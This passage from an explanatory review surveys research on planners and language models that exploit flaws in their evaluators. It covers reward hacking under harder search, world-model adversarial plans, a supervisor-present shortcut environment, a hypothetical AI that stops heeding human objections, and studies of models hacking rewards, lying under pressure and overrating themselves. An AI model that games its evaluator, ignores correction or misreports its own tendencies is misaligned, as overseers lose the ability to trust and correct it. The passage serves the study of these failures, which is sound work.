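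Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given situation, doesn't help. Restricting it to a finite list of policies is more promising when the proxy is a reward function. Skalse and colleagues showed that almost any such list has an imperfect proxy that never ranks two policies in the wrong order. The 2026 paper adds a missing condition to their theorem, which excludes an unusual special case, and shows that world models have no similar guarantee.

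An error in prediction can always be restated as an error in evaluation, because for any exploitable pair of models, one can construct a proxy reward that misranks the same two policies. But some errors in evaluation can't be restated as errors in prediction. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing the left button and another rewards pressing the right, whatever else happens. They rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders, but no mistake in predicting the world could reverse either ranking, because each reward depends only on which button is pressed.

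These results are weaker than they may sound. They prove that a misranked pair exists, but the difference between the two policies may be tiny, and the planner may never choose between them. The paper therefore also defines a version that counts only reversals larger than some amount $\varepsilon$ under both models. If reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step, no reversal can be that large as long as the planner looks no further ahead than

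$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's largest error in predicting the next step, measured as a difference in probability. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and the planner tolerates reversals worth one step of full reward, it can safely look about 11 steps ahead. If its model were a hundred times as accurate, it could look about 101 steps ahead. The planner can therefore hold back by looking less far ahead, as well as by considering fewer plans. But $\delta$ is the worst-case error, which a planner can't infer from its average accuracy. The limit also assumes a correct reward function, so a short horizon wouldn't protect the planner from a flaw in its evaluator.

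### What the planner must know about its own errors

For restraint to be rational, the planner must care about something other than the score, and it must know what happens to true value at the very top of its rankings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the second condition precise. Let $u$ be a plan's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let $r(u)$ be the average true value of plans at that rank. The expected true value of the best of $n$ plans is

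$$\int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

*Whether or Where?* (2026) studies how true value, $r(u)$, varies with rank, $u$, within a fixed pool of candidates. As the number of candidates compared, $n$, grows, the formula for the expected true value of the chosen plan gives more weight to values of $u$ close to 1. The paper calls the point where this expected value stops rising the hacking threshold. A planner could know $r(u)$ perfectly for the bottom 99 per cent of its plans and still have no idea when to stop searching.

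The planner would find it hard to learn from experience how rare holes are. To be 95 per cent confident that they are rarer than one in 10,000, it would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen plans and find no holes. It would also need a way to check the plans without relying on its own evaluator. If a hole could destroy the workshop, the planner couldn't check plans by trying them out.

The planner's own record would also mislead it, because the record covers only the plans it chose. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated decision-makers who could see the true values of only the options they had selected. The true values of all the options averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 1. An analysis of the selected options alone put the average at 4.13 and the standard deviation at 0.73, and it underestimated the random errors in the estimates. A method that included the scores of the rejected options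 recovered the right figures, so a planner should keep a record of the plans it rejects. But that method relied on knowing the general shape of the error distribution, and a planner that assumed normally distributed errors would not account for holes in its evaluator.

Even a planner that knew all this would guard only against what it counts as errors. *Goodhart's Curse* describes an AI that treats its current values as an estimate of a formal target that its designers defined in terms of human brains. While the AI is uncertain about the target, it listens when people object to its plans. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain what the target is. But the designers made a mistake in the definition, and the target turns out to be giving people heroin. The AI no longer treats shouts of "stop!" as evidence about its values, and it has no reason to search less widely, because by its own standard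 there are no errors left to avoid.

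## Experiments with planners that search against a learned evaluator

The last section's examples used invented rates of holes in the evaluator. Researchers can measure how much harm a real evaluator's flaws do by making a planner search harder and checking what its plans achieve. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with simulated robots.

### Robots that plan for what people prefer

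In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied robots whose evaluator learned from preferences. A person compares two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. A small neural network learns from many such choices to score behaviour so that the preferred clips get higher totals.

The planner starts from a "cloned policy", a program that imitates recorded behaviour. At each moment, it takes the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps, makes 256 noisy copies and simulates them all. The evaluator scores each copy. The planner then averages the copies, giving more weight to those with higher scores, carries out the first action of the average and starts again. Engineers call this method model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. A plan with score $\hat{J}_i$ gets a weight of

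$$w_i \propto \exp(\hat{J}_i/\lambda)$$

The temperature, $\lambda$, sets how hard the planner searches. If $\lambda$ is very large, all plans count equally, whatever their scores. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the planner follows the highest-scoring plan. Harder search here means relying more on the scores, not considering more plans. Bakshi and Bose call a temperature of 3 gentle and 0.01 hard.

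In the main experiments, the planner used the true simulator, so it always predicted the results of its actions correctly and any false score came from the evaluator. Bakshi and Bose also ran the planner with an evaluator that used the true reward, to see how much harm the search did by itself.

In two of the tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, a simulated robot runs or hops. Crowd workers provided the labels for these, and agreed with the true ranking on 73 per cent of the cheetah pairs and 64 per cent of the hopper pairs. In the other tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. A program that imitated an imperfect human judge produced most of the labels for these. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs of clips, with the clips in random order. When they had a preference, it matched the true ranking about 97 per cent of the time.

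The table shows the average true return, which is the total reward by the task's own standard.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
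| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search cut true return by up to 76 per cent. With human labels, hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy alone opened it in all 10 of its runs. On Hopper, hard search did worse than gentle search even with the perfect evaluator, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and didn't predict its falls. The learned evaluator therefore did not cause all of the loss there.

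Harder search sometimes helped. On the window task, it helped with every number of labels that Bakshi and Bose tried. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it no longer did harm on the drawer task, where true return rose from 899 to 948, but on the plate task true return still fell from 977 to 319.

### Why the usual test gave no warning

Engineers usually test an evaluator on held-out pairs, which are labelled comparisons kept out of its training. The evaluators in these experiments ordered 75 to 97 per cent of such pairs correctly. The one trained on human labels for the drawer had the highest accuracy, 97 per cent, but led to the worst planning.

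Bakshi and Bose traced this to the 55 of 300 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return and trained a new evaluator, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 of these pairs at random. But when they kept only the pairs the person could tell apart, hard search never opened the drawer, even with those pairs in the correct order. The planner compares 256 versions of the same plan, so it depends on the order of close pairs, which the person's labels didn't contain.

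The held-out pairs also differed from the plans that the planner had to compare. With 500 synthetic labels, the drawer evaluator ordered 88 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robots, describes this as a general problem. Researchers measure an evaluator's accuracy on behaviour that was not found by searching for high scores, so the measured accuracy overstates how reliable the evaluator will be during a search.

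On the drawer task with synthetic labels, searching harder raised the evaluator's score for the robot's behavior but lowered the true return. In one recorded run, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that the training data didn't cover. The evaluator still gave the outcome a high score afterwards, as in the example of the shed full of moissanite.

In the plate task, and in the drawer task with human labels, the evaluator's score for the robot's behaviour fell along with true return. In one run with human labels, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle. The planner kept choosing promising plans and replacing them before they produced results. This failure is closer to the diamond planner's mistake about the catalyst, since the result fell short even by the evaluator's standard. Bakshi and Bose offer this division as an interpretation and don't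 claim to have proved it.

### When a search can guarantee a gain

Bakshi and Bose also worked out how hard a planner can safely search if it knows the typical size of its evaluator's errors. Let $\Delta$ be the true gain from weighting the plans by score instead of equally, and let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the gain according to the evaluator. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors across the plans. An error that affects every plan equally doesn't matter, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Lemma 1 states that

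$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

The weights average 1, so $s$ measures how far the planner is from weighting all $N$ plans equally. If it weights the best $k$ plans equally and ignores the rest, $s$ is $\sqrt{N/k - 1}$. The one-line proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The planner can therefore guarantee a gain of $\hat{\Delta} - \sigma_e s$. Suppose the diamond planner considers 256 plans, whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 grams. The table gives approximate results for two evaluators.

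| Plans it averages | Gain by score | Guaranteed gain, errors of 20 g | Guaranteed gain, errors of 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 g | 0 g | 0 g |
| Best 128 | 80 g | 60 g | −20 g |
| Best 64 | 130 g | 90 g | −50 g |
| Best 16 | 200 g | 120 g | −190 g |
| Best 1 | 280 g | −40 g | −1,300 g |

The planner can guarantee a gain with the better evaluator if it averages the best 16 plans, but not if it picks the top one. With the worse evaluator, it cannot guarantee a better result than it would get by ignoring the scores.

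Theorem 1 generalizes this pattern. Let $\sigma_{\hat{J}}$ be the standard deviation of the scores. If $\sigma_e \ge \sigma_{\hat{J}}$, no way of weighting the plans can guarantee a gain:

$$\max_w \left(\hat{\Delta} - \sigma_e s\right) = 0$$

If the errors are smaller than this, the best guarantee is positive. The planner gets it by ignoring plans below a cutoff score, $c$, and weighting the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it:

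$$w_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\hat{J}_i - c}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda s = \sigma_e$$

The second equation tells the planner when to stop lowering the temperature.

Considering more plans weakens the guarantee for the top plan. As the number of plans $N$ grows, the top score rises only slowly if scores are normally distributed, while the possible error rises with $\sqrt{N - 1}$. The last section's calculations were less pessimistic because they assumed normally distributed errors, which are rarely very large. Lemma 1 allows for the worst case, in which the top plan is a hole and almost all of the evaluator's error falls on it.

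### How the repairs did

To use the theorem, a planner must know how large its evaluator's errors are. A common way to estimate them is to train several evaluators and measure how much they disagree. Bakshi and Bose trained five, but the disagreement among the evaluators understated the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8. The evaluators had learned from the same labels and shared many mistakes.

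Bakshi and Bose therefore calibrated the planner on 100 pairs of its own proposals. An oracle, which knew the true returns, ranked each pair. If the evaluator ordered a share $c$ of the pairs correctly, the planner estimated the correlation between score and true return as

$$\hat{\rho} = \sin\left(\pi\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

It then set the estimated error to $\sqrt{1 - \hat{\rho}^2}$ times the spread of the scores. This estimate is about 31 per cent of the spread for an evaluator that orders 90 per cent of the pairs correctly. It rises to 95 per cent for one that orders 60 per cent correctly, and the planner then barely searches. If the evaluator orders half or fewer correctly, the planner ignores its scores.

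This was the safest repair. With synthetic labels, the planner opened the drawer and moved the plate in every run, and achieved 86 to 94 per cent of the cloned policy's return. With human labels, it did not search and again opened the drawer every time. But the cloned policy alone did slightly better in all of these cases, so the rule mostly worked by preventing damage. On the window task, hard search would have done better than this cautious rule.

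A simpler repair subtracted the five evaluators' disagreement from their average score. With synthetic labels, it raised the return on the drawer task from 504 to 801, but with human labels the return reached only 261. None of the repairs that kept the search intensive worked with the human labels.

In practice, a person would have to replace the oracle. When one author's comparisons were used to calibrate an evaluator trained on the same author's labels, the robot opened the drawer in 5 runs out of 10. With the other author's comparisons, it succeeded in all 10. Correcting for the many pairs that the first author couldn't tell apart also raised success to all 10 runs. Even so, a person can't detect a mistake that they share with the evaluator.

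Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped the most. When Bakshi and Bose spent half of their 500 labels on it, hard search scored 834 on the drawer instead of 504. Subtracting the five evaluators' disagreement as well raised the score to 975, which was better than the cloned policy's.

The experiments were small, with most results coming from 10 runs and only two people supplying the new human labels. Bakshi and Bose used Claude, an AI model, for the experiment code, the derivations and the writing, though they reviewed all of it. The lemma is easy to check by hand, but nobody has yet reported repeating the experiments.

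*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar effect in robot models that choose among several candidate actions. In one group of safety tasks with a faulty evaluator, increasing the number of candidate actions from 30 to 75 cut safe completions from 82 to 70 per cent. These tasks showed some of the clearest reward hacking, so the figures aren't typical.

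### Plans that fool a world model

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners whose errors came mainly from their predictions. Each planner used a learned world model to predict how a scene would change after a series of actions. It was given an image as its goal and scored each plan by how close the predicted final scene was to that image in the world model's internal representation.

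One planner used the cross-entropy method. It generated 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and generated new sequences similar to those. After 30 rounds, it returned the average of its final distribution over action sequences. Tian and colleagues ran the plan from every round in the simulator to see whether more searching improved the plan.

In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds. On 64 of the 122 problems that the planner solved in at least one round, it replaced a working plan with one that had a lower predicted cost but failed.

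The researchers tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plans failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that the search had solved at some point. In the other six, they failed on at most 8 per cent of such problems.

They then tested whether the world model's predictions could be used to identify plans that would fail. They measured how often each of several scores rated a failing plan as worse than a successful one; chance would give 0.5. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The best score that used only the predictions got 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The predicted final scenes looked realistic even when the plans failed, because the search had selected plans whose predicted endings resembled the goal.

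On Wall, the researchers traced the cause to the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out validation data had looked normal.

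In *VPFlow* (2026), accurate predictions also failed to produce good plans. Training a world model to predict its own next internal state reduced its prediction errors at least tenfold on all four datasets, but the success rate didn't improve on any of them and fell from 78.4 to 28.0 per cent on one. This failure had a different cause, which was that the model's internal states had collapsed and lost information the planner needed.

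### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues repaired the planners by adding a second, much smaller network that takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions would lead from one to the other. If these differ from the actions in the plan, the model's prediction is probably wrong.

The world models predicted one state for every five actions. Many different sets of five actions lead to the same state, so the network estimates only their sum. The planner adds the mismatch, $r$, to the predicted cost, $\hat{c}$, with a weight $\kappa$:

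$$\tilde{c} = \hat{c} + \kappa r$$

Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 5, and a good plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. If $\kappa$ is 1, the bad plan's total is 6 and the good plan's is 4, so the planner chooses the good one. The check works whenever the difference in mismatch is large enough to outweigh the bad plan's lower predicted cost.

On Wall, the check raised success after 30 rounds from 39 to 76 per cent. Correcting the training data raised it to 82 per cent, so the check recovered most of the loss without anyone finding the faulty labels. Stopping at the best round reached only 56 per cent, and penalizing disagreement among five world models reached 61 per cent. On Cube, the check raised success from 64 to 79 per cent.

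The checking network learned from the same recorded data as the world model, so it wasn't fully independent. But it solved a different problem and used the actions in the plan, which the predicted cost ignored. The planner also searched for plans that did well on the check, so it could have exploited the check too. With 60 rounds on Wall, success with the check fell to 65 per cent, still far above the 28 per cent without it.

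The check brought no significant gain for the six planners that already kept most of their good plans, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. The standard Wall procedure also limits the damage by stopping each search after 10 rounds and letting the agent plan again. With a second plan, success was 88 per cent without the check and 89 per cent with it. A planner that can notice a failure and try again may not need to detect a bad plan beforehand.

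### Pessimism and ensembles in other planners

Many planners use a learned value function to estimate the reward they will earn after their simulated plans end. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added a search to MR.Q, a program that normally acts without one. Its average score on a set of simulated robot tasks called Gym fell from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is the score of a standard learning program. MR.Q's world model was about as accurate as that of another program, TD-MPC2, which usually benefited from the same search.

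Chang and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to overestimated values. The search chose the actions in the training data, but the value function was learning to evaluate a separate policy that would have chosen other actions. The value function had little data on those other actions and often overestimated their value.

Their repair was to train ten value functions and always use the lowest estimate. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the training target became

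$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \min_{i \le 10} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

where $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ is the separate policy. The planner also used the lowest value when scoring its simulated plans. With this change and a few smaller ones, the program scored 1.54 on Gym. On a set of tasks with a humanoid robot that has hands, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.31 for MR.Q without a search. Using two value functions instead of ten lost most of these gains. On a third set of tasks, however, the repaired planner did slightly worse than MR.Q without a search.

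Search can also fail when the evaluator has no errors to exploit. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which only one of ten actions is correct at every step and any mistake makes the reward unreachable. A planner with a perfect world model and a perfect value function tries 1,000 random plans. If each plan has three steps, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. With ten steps, the chance is about one in ten million.

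*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) argues that a planner's overestimates can persist even when it acts on them and gets worse results than predicted. As the search moves further from the policy that the value function evaluates, the agent collects less data about that policy, and the errors accumulate. However, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found that TD-MPC2 had much smaller value errors when it trained with a search, probably because it explored more widely. Search can therefore create errors or help correct them, depending on which actions the agent tries.

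Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, studied plans that a program makes while reviewing old experience. It never carries out these plans, so it may never discover their errors. The program uses them to train its policy, and the researchers changed how it chose them by subtracting a penalty from each plan's estimated return, $\hat{Q}$:

$$\hat{Q} - \beta\hat{\sigma}$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}$ measures the disagreement among several predictions, and $\beta$ controls how cautious the program is. The penalty helped on tasks that can end early but not on the others. On one humanoid walking task, a $\beta$ of 10 worked better than either no penalty or a $\beta$ of 30. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) also found that cautious combinations of predictions did much better than optimistic ones on a task that can end early. This makes sense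 if one mistake can deprive the agent of all later reward. A diamond planner would likewise have more reason to be cautious about a catalyst that might destroy the press than about one that might waste an afternoon.

The planner in *DynamAuction* (2026), which bids in repeated auctions, needed no such protection. Adding moderate random errors to its learned valuations reduced its reward by about 0.17, from roughly 4.3. This is a milder test than the one on Wall, because random errors don't create a consistent flaw that a search can find repeatedly.

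A weak evaluator may also make little difference. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), robots chose among 16 predicted courses of action. They succeeded 50.2 per cent of the time when choosing at random and 51.6 per cent when choosing by learned value. An oracle with access to the outcomes reached 59.4 per cent.

### What these planners reveal about reflection

These planners found flaws in their evaluators because they selected plans with high scores, as Millidge predicted. None of them was trying to mislead its evaluator, and none had a model of itself or a concept of an evaluator flaw.

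The experiments support part of Turner's third premise, that a reflective planner would expect to get less of what it values if it searched for plans that fool its evaluator. Searching hard for high scores often produced worse results, even though these planners weren't looking for flaws. But Turner concluded that a planner able to predict this would avoid such a search. No planner in these experiments could make that prediction, so the experiments can't test his conclusion.

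Bakshi and Bose's calibrated planner came closest to being reflective. It had an estimate of its evaluator's reliability and stopped searching when the estimate was too low, as Turner would expect of a reflective planner. But Bakshi and Bose wrote this rule, and an oracle supplied the rankings, so the planner didn't choose to be careful.

The results on Wall also show that a planner using its world model to inspect each finished plan would miss most of the bad ones. To benefit from self-knowledge, Turner's planner would need to know how such searches usually turn out. Tian and colleagues' test provides this knowledge by running the plans from every round on about 50 problems. An engineer can learn from the test that long searches are unreliable without knowing which plans are bad.

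However, the engineer learns this by running the plans. Suppose the planner on Wall could simulate its own search but could judge the results only with its flawed world model. The model would predict that 30 rounds lead to a better plan than 11, since the predicted cost keeps falling. The planner would then have a reason to keep searching, even if it cared only about reaching the goal.

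## Experiments on whether systems can predict their own behaviour and value changes

The robot planners in the last section had no model of themselves. Researchers have tested self-prediction in other systems, mainly small learning agents and large language models, but the tests measure at least three different abilities. One is predicting a single output, such as the answer to a given question. Another is describing a tendency, such as how often the system gives in when a user disagrees. A third is foreseeing how a change to the system, such as further training, would affect what it does or values.

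The argument that a reflective planner avoids fooling itself depends most on the planner foreseeing changes to its values, and so does the realistic agent's reason for keeping its goal. A planner that knew its own tendencies could also tell which of its scores to distrust. Predicting a single output helps least, because a planner can correctly predict that it will give the new catalyst 600 points without knowing whether the catalyst deserves them.

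### An agent that checks what it is about to learn

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents an agent that predicts how a new experience would change it and judges the result by its current values. The method, MCVL, applies the realistic agent's rule to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Many reinforcement learners store their experiences in a memory and train on random samples from it. Each experience records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. If such an agent stumbles on a way to game its reward, it stores the experience, and later training teaches it to do the same thing again. MCVL adds a check before the agent stores anything:

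1. The agent acts, then compares the reward it received with the reward it had predicted. If the two are close, it stores the experience without checking further.
2. If they differ, the agent makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, 5,000 by default. One copy learns only from the existing memory, and the other also learns from the new experience.
3. The agent simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with its current evaluator, which stays fixed during the comparison.
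4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as high as the other, the agent stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the task.
5. The agent trains on its memory as usual, which also updates its evaluator.

The score for a simulated run of $n$ steps is

$$\hat{G} = \hat{r}_0 + \gamma \hat{r}_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} \hat{r}_{n-1} + \gamma^n \hat{q}$$

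Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the reward that the learned reward model predicts for step $t$, and $\hat{q}$ is the value that the learned value function estimates for everything after the run ends. The reward model and value function together make up the current evaluator.

In the simplest environment, the agent moves a box by stepping on arrows, and the designers want the box to go up. A cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5 points, but an agent that keeps collecting it also keeps moving the box down. The first bonus surprises the agent, so it trains two copies, one that learns from the experience and one that doesn't. The copy that learns from it keeps going back for the bonus. The current evaluator has never learned to value the bonus, so it gives this copy the lower score, and the agent discards the experience. In another version, the agent can collect the bonus and still move the box up,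 and it accepts the experience.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in seven environments, with ten runs in each. One was a version of the grid with rocks and diamonds, in which a switch raised the reward for rocks to 10. In another, the agent lost points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor was present. Three simulated robots could earn false bonuses from a hidden button or a faulty sensor. The ordinary learners exploited these flaws, while MCVL achieved about the same true performance as an agent trained on the true reward. On the robots, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary learner.

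The agent had to look far enough ahead for the check to prevent hacking reliably. Comparing its behaviour before and after a single training step wasn't enough, because its behaviour changed only once its evaluator had started to favour the bonus, and by then the evaluator rated the change favourably. This fits Turner's claim that a planner has to recognize a dangerous thought before the thought affects its judgement.

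### What the agent's evaluator must already know

MCVL needs some experience without reward hacking so that its evaluator can learn what the designers want. In the grid environments, Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agent in a safe version without the flaw. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the false bonuses. On the box task, MCVL behaved like the ordinary learner when it had no initial training, but all ten runs avoided the bonus after 300 steps of initial training.

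Opryshko and colleagues also proved a guarantee that applies when the evaluator's estimate for each copy is within $\varepsilon$ of that copy's true performance by the designers' standard. The agent will then reject any experience that would lower its true performance by more than $2\varepsilon$, and will never reject one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. If the diamond planner's estimates were off by at most 20 grams, for example, it would reject any lesson that would lower its true performance by more than 40 grams.

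Small errors in predicted reward add up over a simulated run. If $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward prediction and $\varepsilon_Q$ the largest error in the value function, and the simulation is otherwise exact, then

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 and 30 steps, the limit is about $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$.

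The guarantee offers almost no protection when the evaluator endorses a substitute. An evaluator that counts 5,000 grams of moissanite as diamond has an error of 5,000 grams, so the agent might accept a lesson that makes it lose all its diamonds. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts instead of following the track. If the evaluator had already learned to value boosts, MCVL would not stop the agent from pursuing them.

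The check also depends on the agent's world model. In one environment, the agent waters tomatoes, but a bucket acts as a simple delusion box by making every square look like watered tomatoes. MCVL avoided the bucket only because the researchers supplied a world model that tracked the real tomatoes.

The forecasts' own contribution is less clear. Opryshko and colleagues also froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from everything, with no check. This did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven environments. On the supervisor task, however, true performance collapsed, and nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. So a sound reward model was often enough without forecasts, but the forecasts helped when the initial training had left errors in the model.

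This is the most direct experimental support for judging changes to oneself by current values. But the researchers built the check into the agent, and the part that chooses actions doesn't use the forecasts. The agent finds the false bonus by exploring, and the check only stops it from learning to seek the bonus. A reflective planner would have to predict the bonus's effect beforehand and choose to avoid it.

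### Language models predicting their own answers

Language models can make such predictions when asked, without training copies of themselves. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, a model had to predict whether it would choose the more profitable option if asked whether a company should charge for software updates. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) each model on facts about its own answers, then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On new sets of questions, each model predicted its own answers better than the second model did. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have some access to information about themselves that others lack.

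In the online discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of the researchers said their paper discussed "self-simulation" as a possible mechanism, in which a model works out its answer and then reports the property it was asked about. The researcher didn't think the hypothetical question was just a rephrasing of the original, because models did poorly at it without fine-tuning. The researcher also said it was easy to find tasks where models had no advantage in predicting themselves. One sceptical reply was that fine-tuning might only have taught the models to treat the hypothetical question as a rephrasing.

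*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another problem with the comparison. Two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, even if neither can introspect. The paper's own tests found no introspection about knowledge of language.

If self-simulation is the explanation, it gives a planner little protection, because a planner that predicts its score for a plan by scoring the plan will repeat any mistake in its evaluator. The planner needs to predict what influences its judgement. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested something closer to this by training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. The training also helped with a type of question it hadn't covered, in which a model sees an answer it gave after a hint and must predict whether it would change that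 answer without the hint. The paper doesn't claim that the models do this by introspection.

### Describing a tendency

In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in specific ways and then asked the models about themselves. Models trained to write insecure code could say so, for example by stating "The code I write is insecure". The researchers had trained in the behaviour deliberately, so they knew what a correct description would be. A planner would need to describe flaws that nobody had intended.

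In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models can predict their own ordinary tendencies. They studied nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and ran three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Nine sets of tests covered behaviour such as reward hacking, lying under pressure and giving in to users. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour in different situations, such as how often it gave up a correct answer in each school subject, and then asked the model to predict these rates.

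For an unusually strict comparison, Blandfort and Pawar also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked whether other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour as well as its own answers did. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | All tests | Reward hacking |
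|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Other models asked about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.89 |

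In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, asking a model about itself was never better than asking it about AI agents in general. Larger models didn't clearly do better either, although the data can't rule out a small improvement. When they gave each model a record of its own past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19, but a separate model given the same record reached 0.28.

The reward hacking results are the closest test here of whether a model can predict that it will game a score. They need careful interpretation because the models tended to hack in the same situations. Only about 10 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, so each model had little distinctive behaviour to predict. Even so, the models were poor at predicting the pattern they shared.

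A planner may therefore not need private knowledge of itself. If planners with similar training tend to exploit the same flaws, it could learn more from the record of how other planners behaved than from introspection. But it would have to look at that record and accept that the evidence applies to itself.

The models were also biased in their own favour. On tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. A planner with this bias would underestimate how often its evaluator errs, which was the worse mistake in the earlier example with rare holes.

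A model that knows how an evaluator can be fooled may still fool it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured whether models could predict what a flawed test of their code would accept. In its environment, visible reward hacking appeared only in models that could measurably make such predictions. Models may also recognise what they are doing at the time. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents identified the shortcut or questioned their own method in 404 of the 681 runs that involved reward hacking. In both cases the scorer was outside the model, so misleading it needn't have conflicted with the model's own values. The results fit Shah's point that a grader-optimiser can also have self-knowledge.

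### Noticing interference

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal state and checked whether the model's description of itself changed too. Questions alone can't show whether such a description comes from the model's internal state or from text about AI in its training data. Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity for a comparison text to get a representation of "all caps". He added this representation to the model's activity during a new conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In control trials, he added nothing.

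When Lindsey injected a concept into the right part of the network at the right strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named it about 20 per cent of the time. Other models did so less often. Opus 4.1 could report an injection before the concept had affected its text, so it could not have inferred this from its own words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about zero for the two Opus models.

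In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered a question with the unrelated word "bread". When asked, the model called the answer an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the answer as intentional. A planner's self-deception could similarly pass its own check if the interference also altered its record of its intentions.

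Several groups have since repeated the injection experiment with other models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open-source models could detect that something was wrong but not identify it, and often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the probabilities a model gave to possible answers showed that it had detected the injection, even though it usually answered that it hadn't. The paper also describes a study in which models couldn't reliably distinguish an injection from an equivalent change to their input text.

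Training greatly affects this ability. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injections best when they answered as the assistant they had been trained to be. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which a small amount of fine-tuning raised detection to up to 95.5 per cent, with no false alarms. The fine-tuned models correctly named 71.2 per cent of concepts they hadn't seen in training.

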